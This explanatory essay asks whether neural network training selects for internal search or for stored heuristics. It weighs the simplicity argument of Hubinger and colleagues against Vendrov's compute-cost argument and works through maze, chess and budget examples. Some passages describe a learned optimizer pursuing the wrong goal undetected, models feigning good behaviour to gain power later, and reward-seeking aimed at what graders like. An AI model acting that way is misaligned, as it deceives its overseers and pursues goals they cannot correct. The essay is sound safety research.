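# Whether Training Selects for Search: Simplicity Pressure Versus Compute Cost

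## Search, heuristics and the pressures that training applies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training sets from data. Nobody writes down the procedure by which the trained network turns an input into an output. That procedure might be a search, in which the network generates or represents several candidate outputs, evaluates them against a criterion and picks one that scores well. Or it might consist of heuristics, which are stored rules that map features of the input to an output without comparing candidates at run time. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety disagree about which of the two training favours. One argument is that training tends to favour short descriptions, and a search procedure is a short description of complicated behaviour. The opposing argument is that search takes computation, and a network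 can do only a fixed amount of computation for each output.

### How training selects a policy

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights. It runs the network on a batch of examples, and a loss function turns the outputs into a single number for how bad they were. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The method moves each weight a small step the other way,

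$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then it takes another batch and does the same again, often for millions of steps.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A trained network's policy is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it implements. Gradient descent selects a policy indirectly, by changing the network's weights. The loss depends only on the output of the forward pass, not on how the network computed it.

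A model that searches and a model that runs on a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on every training example, in which case both have the same loss. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described this as a problem of unidentifiability in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Which model training produces then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The most discussed inductive bias is simplicity bias, the tendency to find simpler functions among those that fit.

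### Two ways through a maze

Suppose the task is to get through a maze. The crudest policy is a stored list of turns, such as left, right, right, left. It takes almost no work to follow but is useless in any other maze. A better stored policy is the wall-follower's rule, which is to keep one hand on the wall and walk. If all the walls connect to the outer boundary, this rule leads from the entrance to the exit without any memory. But a walker who starts in the middle, next to a detached block of wall, may circle that block forever. The rule is a good heuristic, and following it never requires comparing paths.

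Breadth-first search instead explores the maze, visiting cells in order of their distance from the start and recording the neighbour from which it reached each one. When it reaches the exit, it follows these records backwards to find the shortest path. The same few lines of code work for any maze and any start and end points. But the program may have to visit nearly every cell before it can answer, and it has to remember where it has been.

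Most practical algorithms combine search and heuristics. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, searches by first trying the cells that look closest to the goal, commonly by straight-line distance. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, explains that such a heuristic comes from solving a much easier version of the problem, in which the walls are ignored, and using the answer to guide the search on the original. Because a search can contain heuristics, finding them in a network does not rule out search.

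It is better to place systems on a scale according to how many alternatives they consider. A lookup table is at one end because it stores an answer for every input and considers no alternatives. A thermostat is near that end, since it compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Tree search guided by heuristics is much further along. A chess program that uses it examines some lines of play and skips most. Brute-force enumeration is at the far end because it tries every alternative.

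Chess shows how much playing strength a program can gain by moving along this scale. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, and Leela Chess Zero, which builds on it. Each entered in three versions. The first used only the policy network, which proposes a move outright. The second used only the value network, which estimates how good a position is, and chose moves by comparing the positions one move ahead. The third combined both networks with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Strength is measured in Elo points, the usual chess rating.

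| Version | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value network alone | 1992 | 2418 |
| Networks with tree search | 2470 | 2858 |

Within each column, the program plays better when it compares more candidates. Comparisons across the columns mean little, since the two programs differ in size and training.

### Doing the work in advance

Gradient descent is itself a search, over settings of the weights. Training can therefore do optimization in advance and store the result, so that the network need not repeat the work at run time. This is called amortization. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to statistical inference and explains it as spreading out the computation needed to solve many similar problems. Each problem has a context $x$, and the task is to find the $y$ that minimises some objective $f(y; x)$. A solver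 starts afresh for each $x$. An amortized model learns to predict the solution directly from $x$, and in its pure form it never evaluates $f$ after training. In one of Amos's examples, involving images of handwritten digits, a trained model answered a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

The main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues is a large-scale example of amortization. They used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to estimate the value of every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and took roughly 8,864 days of computing on a single machine. They then trained a 16-layer network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents on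 the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Stockfish at the same 50 milliseconds per move was still about 400 points stronger in the tournament, so the distillation was incomplete.

The paper describes the player as using no explicit search. That is fair by the standards of chess engines, but not quite exact if search is a matter of degree, because the player does look one move ahead. To choose a move, the surrounding program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about thirty, and takes the one with the highest value. Playing strength cannot show whether anything resembling a deeper search happens inside the network's 16 layers.

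Amortization can also be partial. A semi-amortized model, in Amos's terms, makes a learned first guess and then improves it over a few steps using the objective. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, also distinguishes direct optimization, which computes a fresh answer to each new situation, from amortized optimization, and notes that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo use both, with stored judgements guiding the tree search. For Millidge, the puzzle about learned search is whether training an amortized model sometimes produces a direct optimizer inside it.

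### What counts as search

Most of this debate stems from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on what the system computes, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. A network trained by gradient descent may also lack any internal search, or it may carry one out. If it does search, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and calls the training process that produced it the base optimizer. The paper draws an analogy with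 evolution, in which plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains also search for ways to reach goals of their own.

The word "search" has no agreed definition, and the literature uses it in two senses. In the narrow sense, search is the evaluation of candidates. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, defines it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. This follows Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, who distinguished selection, where a process can try out options and get feedback on each, from control, where it gets only one real attempt. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies but cannot compare one flight with another.

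The broad sense defines search by what a procedure can do and leaves open how it does it. For Wentworth, general-purpose search is any procedure that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a procedure is retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal and will plan for that one instead. Wentworth counts it as search when someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is the tight constraint, finds a free hour, and then picks a nearby shop, without imagining a thousand trips and ranking them. In the comments on the 2022 essay, Vendrov called human problem-solving of this sort "not very search-like", since people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. Vendrov also objected that the broad definition includes Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any alternatives.

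The objection that enumerating candidates takes too much computation is strong against search in the narrow sense but much weaker against a planner that reasons from constraints. But one can estimate how much computation narrow search needs, which is roughly the number of candidates times the computation needed to evaluate each. From here on, "search" has the narrow sense, as a matter of degree, and "general-purpose search" has the broad one. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that the candidates need not be whole solutions. A chess player may search over threats that any good plan must deal with, and an investigator looking inside a network for complete lines of play would miss this kind of search.

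### Three costs

Whether training favours search depends on which kinds of complexity it penalises, and at least three are relevant. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a program or function in a given language. For a function, this usually means the length of the shortest program that computes it, or its Kolmogorov complexity. Total computation is the number of operations a procedure performs. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before.

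Two programs can compute the same function even though the shorter one takes far longer to run. Sorting ten different numbers is an example. Vendrov mentions bogosort, a joke algorithm that shuffles the list at random until it is in order. The program is only a few lines long, but ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it needs about that many shuffles on average. The alternative is a table with one row for each order, giving the rearrangement that sorts it. The table takes up around ten megabytes, but it needs only one lookup to sort the list.

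Serial depth can also vary independently of program length and total computation. With enough processors, a program could test all 3,628,800 rearrangements at once and pick out the one that works. The program would still be short and its total computation would still be enormous, but the longest chain of dependent steps would shrink to a few dozen. Addition is a less wasteful example. Summing 1,024 numbers always takes 1,023 additions. Keeping a running total makes each addition depend on the previous one, so the depth is 1,023. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, reduces the depth to ten.

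*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this kind of counting to networks. Its toy example has one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth (a multiplication, then a simple non-linear function), the second adds 4 (the same two operations with two rounds of addition between them), and the output layer adds 3, for a total of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The paper formally defines a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size. Without that limit, a giant lookup table would count as a circuit, so even a function that takes long serial work could be assigned a low depth.

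In a language model, the chain can continue beyond one forward pass because the model reads back the text it has written. The relevant quantity is opaque serial depth, the serial depth available between one readable intermediate output and the next. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, this is the depth of a single forward pass. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a more specific test for which outputs count as readable. The test is fairly permissive. If a model first learned to imitate human-readable material, its text still counts after the usual kinds of further training, even if that training makes the text hard to follow in practice. Across models with public weights, they find that opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

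A compact search and a large store of heuristics can implement the same policy, but the search has a shorter description, while the heuristics need less computation and serial depth. Training should therefore tend to produce search if it mainly favours short descriptions, and heuristics if computation or serial depth is the main constraint. Which result to expect depends on which of these pressures gradient descent applies to real networks, and how strongly.

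People concerned with AI safety ask whether training selects for search because networks that search may fail differently from those that rely on heuristics. On AXRP, Hubinger gives the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, then used in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. If the model has learned to search for a route to the arrow, it may navigate the larger maze competently but go to the arrow instead of the end, and its behaviour in training would not have revealed this. A model that relies on heuristics tuned to small mazes seems more likely to get lost, which is a less worrying failure in a powerful system. Millidge similarly argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one depends on how well its stored mapping generalizes. The link between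 search and danger is still an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an unsafe objective, and Demski thinks that a powerful controller that does no search could also be severely misaligned.

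## The case that simplicity favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training favours search because search can represent a complicated policy compactly. Hard tasks often need complicated policies, but training is biased towards simple models. Writing out a complicated policy case by case takes a long description, whereas a procedure that searches for the right output in each case can be short. Gradient descent would then only have to find the search procedure, which would produce the details of the policy at run time. The search could also identify at run time which features of its surroundings matter, so the weights would not need to store that information either.

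The argument does not apply to every task. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Random labels in a dataset have no pattern to compress. Hubinger and colleagues expect the most compression on tasks that vary widely in detail but share high-level features. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, yet a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all three.

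### The maze in bits

A stored route through a maze is a list of moves. If each move goes in one of four directions, it takes 2 bits to record, so a route with 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits, and a hundred routes of that length take 200,000. A path-finder such as breadth-first search stays the same length however many mazes there are. If it takes 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of code, it is shorter than the stored routes once there are three or more mazes.

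Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a maze to argue that simplicity can favour search even when the training tasks are not varied. They give no numbers, but with these figures, the path-finder is shorter than a turn-by-turn list of the route through a single maze if that route has more than 2,500 turns. Training that favours short descriptions strongly enough might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze after seeing only one.

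The path-finder can be this short because it takes the maze as input. The walls determine the route, so the path-finder computes it each time instead of storing it.

A list of turns is a weak alternative to search, though. The wall-follower's rule is a stronger one, because it is shorter than breadth-first search. If training contains only mazes in which the rule works and rewards only reaching the exit, a pure preference for short descriptions should select the wall-follower. Search has the advantage only if the task includes something the rule cannot handle, such as detached walls or a reward for taking the shortest route. Compression is thus a strong argument against memorization but a weaker one against good general heuristics, because it favours search only when every shorter heuristic does badly on the task.

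In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network trained directly to play chess well, with reasonable limits on computation, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues later trained a network that does play well, but its strength alone neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

In the version of their paper posted on the Alignment Forum, Hubinger and colleagues list three sources of simplicity bias. The first is an explicit penalty or constraint that the developer builds in. A common penalty is weight decay, which in its basic form adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss,

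$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that do little to improve the fit then shrink towards zero. Sharing weights between parts of a network, or leaving out most of the connections, has a similar effect because it reduces how many numbers training can set independently.

The second source is the network's architecture, which can make simple functions more likely even without a penalty. The third is limited capacity. A network of a given size can represent only functions up to some level of complexity, so training has to get as much performance as possible out of the available weights. This limit can be tight. The chess network learned from more than 50 estimates for every weight, which even at 32 bits per weight leaves less than one bit of storage for each estimate, so it had to find regularities.

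Limited capacity puts less pressure towards simplicity on a network that is large relative to its data, and a developer can switch weight decay off. The bias from architecture would remain in both cases, so the compression argument depends heavily on it. The volume argument is one explanation for this bias. Many different weight settings implement the same function, and together they fill some volume in the space of all possible settings. Randomly chosen weights are more likely to implement a function with a large volume. If gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from all the settings that fit the data, it too will usually end at such a function. According to the argument, simple functions have larger volumes because they leave more of the weights free to take any value.

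A network with two weights shows how a simple function can occupy more of the weight space than a complex one. The network multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $abx$, and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The simplest function it can compute is the flat one, with slope $ab = 0$. The slope is within 0.01 of zero in 5.6% of the square of possible weights, because if one weight is very small, the other can be almost anything. The slope is within 0.01 of 0.5 in only 0.7% of the square, because both weights must be fairly large and each restricts the other to a narrow range. The flat function therefore has about eight times the volume, although nothing in the setup penalises complexity.

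The differences can be far larger in a big network. If a function fixes $k$ bits' worth of the weights and leaves the rest free, it fills a fraction $2^{-k}$ of weight space, so every additional bit halves its volume. A path-finder of 5,000 bits would then have $2^{195{,}000}$ times the volume of 200,000 bits of stored routes. This holds only if a function with a short program also fixes few bits of the weights, which may not be true of search. Gradient descent also follows a path from a single starting point instead of sampling weights at random, so it could miss a large region far from that path.

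Some evidence for a related pattern comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. It roughly measures how fast the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as one requires closer agreement in performance, and a low coefficient means a simple solution. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex policies with low regret. In an experiment in a small grid world, regret fell in sudden drops while the coefficient rose in steps, as the theory predicted.

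In that experiment, simple policies appeared first, but a more complex policy replaced them once it earned more reward. This preference for simplicity affects the order in which policies appear and which one training favours when several earn the same reward. It would help search only if a searching policy were simpler, by this measure, than heuristics that earn equal reward, and the grid-world result does not settle whether it is.

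The human brain is the standard example of a searcher produced by an optimization process, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Evolution selects DNA, which then builds the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each is less than a gigabyte, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours compressed designs. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so current networks have no such funnel.

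### Diverse environments

Another argument from Hubinger and colleagues, which does not depend on description length, is about whether optimization happens during training or at run time. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. They hypothesise that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training, the trained network or both.

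Suppose the environment has $N$ different instances and each needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends $f(x)$ of them on producing a network that can apply $x$ bits of optimization at run time. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the policy directly, and because no two instances share a policy, each gets only $1/N$ of them. The network's own search concentrates on whichever instance it faces, so it contributes the full $x$ every time. If training maximises the power applied to each instance, it selects

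$$x^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{subject to } P - f(x) \ge 0$$

One more bit of search adds 1 to this sum and subtracts $f'(x)/N$, where $f'(x)$ is the amount of training needed for that bit. The best value of $x$ is therefore where $f'(x) = N$, if the budget allows it. Each bit of search is worth $N$ bits of tuning, so adding more helps until the next one needs more training than that.

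The paper leaves $P$ and $f$ unspecified, so this example uses $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. Then $f'(x) = 2x$, which gives $x^* = N/2$, and the budget runs out at $x = 100$. Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's limited computation also caps $x$, so the last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a cap of 20 bits.

| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance without search | Best $x$ | Bits per instance at best $x$ | Best $x$ up to 20 | Bits per instance with ceiling |
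|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 | 20 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 29.6 |

Search adds almost nothing with ten instances and supplies 50 of the 125 bits with a hundred. With a thousand, the condition $f'(x) = N$ would require 500 bits of search, but learning to search that well would take 250,000 bits, 25 times the budget. Training therefore uses all 10,000 bits on search, reaches $x = 100$ and does no tuning.

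The ceiling makes no difference with ten instances and a modest difference with a hundred. With a thousand, it cuts the total from 100 bits to 29.6. Search still accounts for about two-thirds of those bits, so the formula still favours learning to search, but now in combination with stored heuristics.

Finding a one-in-$2^{20}$ option, or 20 bits of search, takes about a million evaluations if the network tests candidates blindly one by one, and 50 bits would take about $10^{15}$. Good heuristics can greatly reduce these numbers by ruling out bad candidates early. But the formula leaves out this computation, since $f(x)$ covers only the training needed to learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues do accept that penalizing running time would work against search.

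The size of the training budget matters too. With a hundred instances and $P$ raised to 10 million, the best $x$ is still 50, but tuning contributes 99,975 bits per instance, which makes the contribution from search negligible. Many models take vastly more computation to train than to run, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that for such models it is generally better for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics.

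### What the diversity model assumes

The result depends most on the assumption that no two instances share a policy. Suppose instead that 1,000 instances fall into ten groups of 100, and all the instances in a group need the same policy. Tuning for one instance then helps the other 99 in its group, so the relevant $N$ is 10 and the best $x$ drops from 100 to 5. For mazes with connected walls, $N$ is effectively 1, because the wall-follower's rule solves them all.

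Most real tasks are somewhere in between. Two chess positions may need different moves, but in both a queen is usually worth more than a rook and an exposed king is a liability. Much of what the chess network learned from some positions must carry over to others, or it could not play unfamiliar ones well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that $N$ is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They suggest varying the diversity at one level and holding the others constant. That is enough to predict that more diversity means more search, but not how much search a particular training set will produce.

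The model also assumes that the difficulty of learning to search does not depend on $N$. The paper's justification is that optimization is a general algorithm, which looks much the same wherever it is applied. This is reasonable for the part of a search that compares scores and keeps the best, but less convincing for the part that assigns the scores, because a network has to know something about an environment to judge where a plan will lead. If the difficulty of learning to search grew in proportion to $N$, then $N$ would cancel out of the formula and greater diversity would no longer favour search.

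The choice of $f(x) = x^2$ also favours search by assuming that the first few bits of search take almost nothing to build. A working search has to generate candidates, evaluate them and select among them, and it may be useless until all of these parts exist. Suppose that building them takes 2,500 bits before search provides its first bit. Search then helps only if there are more than 100 instances. With ten instances, a network that learned to search anyway would end up with about 752 bits per instance instead of 1,000.

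Even where search would be worth its share of the budget, gradient descent may not find it. The formula assumes that training can compare every way of dividing the budget and choose the best, but gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, most of which have to reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Gradient descent may never reach an excellent search procedure if half-built versions of it perform badly. They expect search to be easier to reach in architectures that can express a wider range of algorithms, such as recurrent networks.

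Training on human behaviour might make search easier to learn. People often choose by comparing options, so a network that predicts their choices probably has to represent that process to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network could then reuse that representation for its own optimization, which would lower $f(x)$ in the model. The suggestion applies directly to language models because they learn mostly from text that people wrote, although predicting what someone will decide need not involve repeating their deliberation.

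If diversity does favour search, developers could reduce the chance of producing a mesa-optimizer by keeping $N$ small. Hubinger and colleagues mention building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. General-purpose language models are the opposite, since a single network learns from a very wide variety of tasks.

### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with total computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. The leading example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward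 and does that.

The prediction resembles the division by $N$ in the older model. When a fixed amount of training covers more environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets less reinforcement, while a strategy that works everywhere gets reinforcement from all of them. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the diversity required grows roughly as a power of the strategy's initial rarity.

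This supports general strategies over local ones, but search is only one kind of general strategy. Reading instructions carefully, checking one's work and doing arithmetic correctly are also useful in many environments, and none of them requires comparing candidates. A model could seek reward by searching, which would mean considering several answers and estimating how a grader would score each, or by following a stored rule, such as always giving the kind of answer that graders tend to like. Van der Weij's prediction supports search in particular only if the environments are too different for any shared set of heuristics to handle. This is close to the assumption that the model of Hubinger and colleagues mostly depended on.

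Reinforcement learning can also select for a trait only if some of the available actions display it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The paper's simplest experiment trained a policy that was a table of action probabilities. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the actions had a second trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions displayed the trait, it could not change, whatever its correlation with reward.

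Diversity can make a rare strategy common, as in *Physics of RL*, but it cannot amplify one that never occurs. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase search by this route only if the model already searches some of the time and earns more reward when it does.

Reward, like the loss, cannot distinguish between two procedures that always behave the same way in training. In the behavioural selection model published by Redwood Research, a pattern of cognition gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was initially. If a search and a set of shared heuristics produce the same outputs, only this initial likelihood can favour one over the other, and simplicity bias is part of it.

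## The case that computation is too scarce for search

The compression argument is based on the length of a procedure's description, not on how long the procedure takes to run. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that a neural network has to finish within a fixed amount of computation, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy.

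### Vendrov's argument

Vendrov contrasts how human programmers and deep learning find programs. A human programmer usually wants the shortest program that solves the problem exactly, because short programs are easy to write and a programmer's time is worth far more than a computer's. With no limit on running time, that program is usually some form of search with a simple objective, and bogosort is the extreme case. Deep learning instead starts with a computation of fixed size and adjusts its parameters to make the output as good as possible. In Vendrov's example, the computation can run for no more than 50 steps in sequence. Each step can use up to 100 million multiply-adds, and intermediate results have to fit into 100 kilobytes. Within those limits, an approximate answer from a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" may well have the lowest loss.

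On these figures, a forward pass takes 5 billion multiply-adds. If evaluating one candidate properly takes 100 million, evaluating 50 candidates uses all the available computation and leaves none for proposing them. Large current models use far more computation, but in a standard network the amount per forward pass is still fixed.

Vendrov concludes that with a fixed budget, replacing a policy with a search for that policy is no longer worthwhile. The replacement saves description length, which gradient descent selects for weakly if at all, but uses up limited computation and memory. Vendrov claims only that the programs gradient descent selects in realistic settings are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe, and does not claim to know what kinds of program they are.

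The argument covers only search in the narrow sense, so it does not rule out goal-directed networks. Gradient descent might still select for control, including hierarchical control, in which higher-level controllers set targets and lower-level ones correct deviations from them. Like a thermostat, a network that works this way could represent outcomes and act to bring them about without comparing candidates.

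Vendrov also expects that training may favor search in domains with few exploitable regularities, such as randomized mazes. Heuristics achieve little there, so a network loses almost nothing by searching, and simplicity bias could tip training toward search. Future training methods might also create an information bottleneck like the genome's, for instance if many machines trained one network together over slow connections, and this would strengthen selection for short descriptions.

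### A cap and a price

In a standard network, every forward pass on inputs of the same size performs the same number of operations, whatever the weights are. A network that searches takes exactly as long as one that looks up a stored answer. If $C(\theta)$ is the computation that the learned procedure needs and $C_{\max}$ is what the network provides, training solves

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } C(\theta) \le C_{\max}$$

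This is a cap on computation. A price would instead add a term to the loss,

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \mu \, C(\theta)$$

where $\mu$ is the penalty for each unit of computation.

If the training objective penalizes computation, every extra candidate makes the objective worse unless it improves the output enough to compensate. If computation is only capped, an extra candidate does harm only by using computation that could have improved the output more in another way. A network much larger than its task requires has computation to spare, so it could search without increasing its loss. Vendrov's argument therefore has force only where computation is scarce for the task. It probably is scarce in language modelling, where larger models keep achieving lower loss.

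Hubinger and colleagues describe an "implicit penalty on time complexity" that arises because all computation has to end when the network produces its output. This penalty is a cap on computation. They note that a network that can save intermediate results and continue from them, as a recurrent network does, has more time to complete a search. They also consider an explicit time penalty, which grows with the amount of computation used, and expect it to make training compute more heuristics in advance.

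Penalties on computation do exist, some of them outside gradient descent. A larger model uses more computation for every output, so developers have a reason to choose a smaller one unless the larger one is sufficiently better. Their choice sets the cap on computation. Training itself penalizes computation if the network's depth adapts to the input and the loss includes a penalty for each additional step, or if a language model's reward falls with the length of its output. A search that never improves the answer would be harmless under a cap that leaves computation to spare, but any of these penalties would select against it.

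Parameters are limited too. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that an algorithm that needs fewer parameters frees the rest for other purposes, which can increase reward. This somewhat weakens Vendrov's contrast. Search uses more computation but may save parameters, and which matters more depends on how much the extra computation and the saved parameters would each reduce the loss if used for something else.

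Carlsmith tries to compare simplicity pressure with compute cost for a different question, whether training favours models that behave well only to gain power later. Such a model may have a simpler goal than an honest one, but it has to reason from that goal to good behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps. If the extra reasoning takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. By a deliberately generous estimate, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more.

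Carlsmith's method can be applied to search, but the result does not carry over because the parameter saving is tiny when models differ only in their goals. A search procedure might replace a whole store of heuristics, as the 5,000-bit path-finder replaced 200,000 bits of routes. Ten serial steps may also take up much less than 0.1% of the computation if the rest of the network does useful work in parallel. Carlsmith acknowledges this and adds that other influences on training, such as when the developer stops it, could easily outweigh differences of this size.

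Increasing model size does not clearly favour either search or heuristics. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's view that larger models provide more computation and so allow simpler algorithms that run for longer. But a larger network usually also has more weights, so it can store more heuristics.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a network has 100 units of computation for each output. It uses $g$ units to work out good proposals and the rest to check them, at $c$ units per check. It outputs the first proposal that passes, and if every check fails, it outputs one more proposal unchecked. If each proposal is right with probability $p$ and there is room for $k$ checks, the chance of a right output is

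$$1 - (1-p)^{k+1}$$

In the second and third columns of the table, $p$ rises in proportion to $g$ and reaches 60% when the whole budget goes into the proposal. The last column is for a task more like a random maze, where a proposal is right 10% of the time no matter how much computation goes into it.

| Units spent on proposals | Better proposals possible, 10 units per check | Better proposals possible, 50 units per check | No better proposals possible, 10 units per check |
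|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80 | 86% | 48% | 27% |
| 60 | 89% | 36% | 41% |
| 50 | 88% | 51% | 47% |
| 20 | 68% | 23% | 61% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 69% |

When each check takes 10 units, the best split uses 60 units on proposals and leaves room for four checks. When each check takes 50 units, the best strategy is to skip checking and put everything into the first guess. Above about 39 units per check, even a single check takes away more from the proposal than it adds. In the maze-like task, the whole budget should go to checking, as Vendrov's caveat suggests.

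In this example, scarce computation therefore keeps the search small, and rules it out only where checking takes a lot of computation relative to the total available.

The example also favors search. It assumes that proposals succeed or fail independently, whereas proposals from the same heuristics would tend to share mistakes. It assumes that generating more proposals takes no further computation once the network has done the initial work. And it assumes that checks are never wrong. If they can be wrong, comparing more candidates gives the network more chances to pick one it has overrated.

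Overrating options is a practical problem in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent called MR.Q performed worse when researchers added a planner, which used the agent's learned model of its environment to compare possible courses of action. This happened even though MR.Q's model was more accurate than that of TD-MPC2, an agent that benefits from the same kind of planning. Using the planner to collect training data also made MR.Q overestimate the value of its options. Search became effective when the agent used the lowest of several value estimates for each option.

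The same work proves that choosing among random plans can fail with high probability even if the model and the value estimates are perfect, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. So search can waste computation unless it has a good way to generate candidate plans. This evidence is less direct about what gradient descent would learn inside a network, because researchers built these planners and attached them to the agents. A network that learned its own search could learn ways of proposing and checking plans that work well together.

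### Why amortization pays

Amortization helps explain why the budget for each output is small. If learning good heuristics takes $T$ extra units of computation and saves $s$ units per output compared with search, it reduces total computation once the model has produced more than $T/s$ outputs.

Generating the chess network's training data took about 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move in the same way, spending 50 milliseconds on each of about thirty legal moves, so the data took as much time as choosing about 510 million moves. Leaving aside the computation for training and running the network, amortization saves computation after that many moves, though the resulting player is somewhat weaker than Stockfish. A model with millions of users could pass such a number quickly. This fits the concession by Hubinger and colleagues that, for many models,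 most of the optimization should happen during training.

However, the training loss for a given set of weights does not depend on how often the model will be run, so the saving does not affect gradient descent. It does matter to developers, who can choose a network that is cheap to run and train it for longer. Amortization therefore works against inner search mostly through the cap developers set on computation per query.

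Amortization also has limits. Millidge explains that an amortized model needs solved examples or some substitute for them, whereas a tree-search chess program needs only the rules and enough computation. In a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search*, Thane Ruthenis argued that agents in the real world often face problems they could not have memorized responses to, which creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving. General heuristics relieve some of that pressure, but they may fail on problems unlike anything in training.

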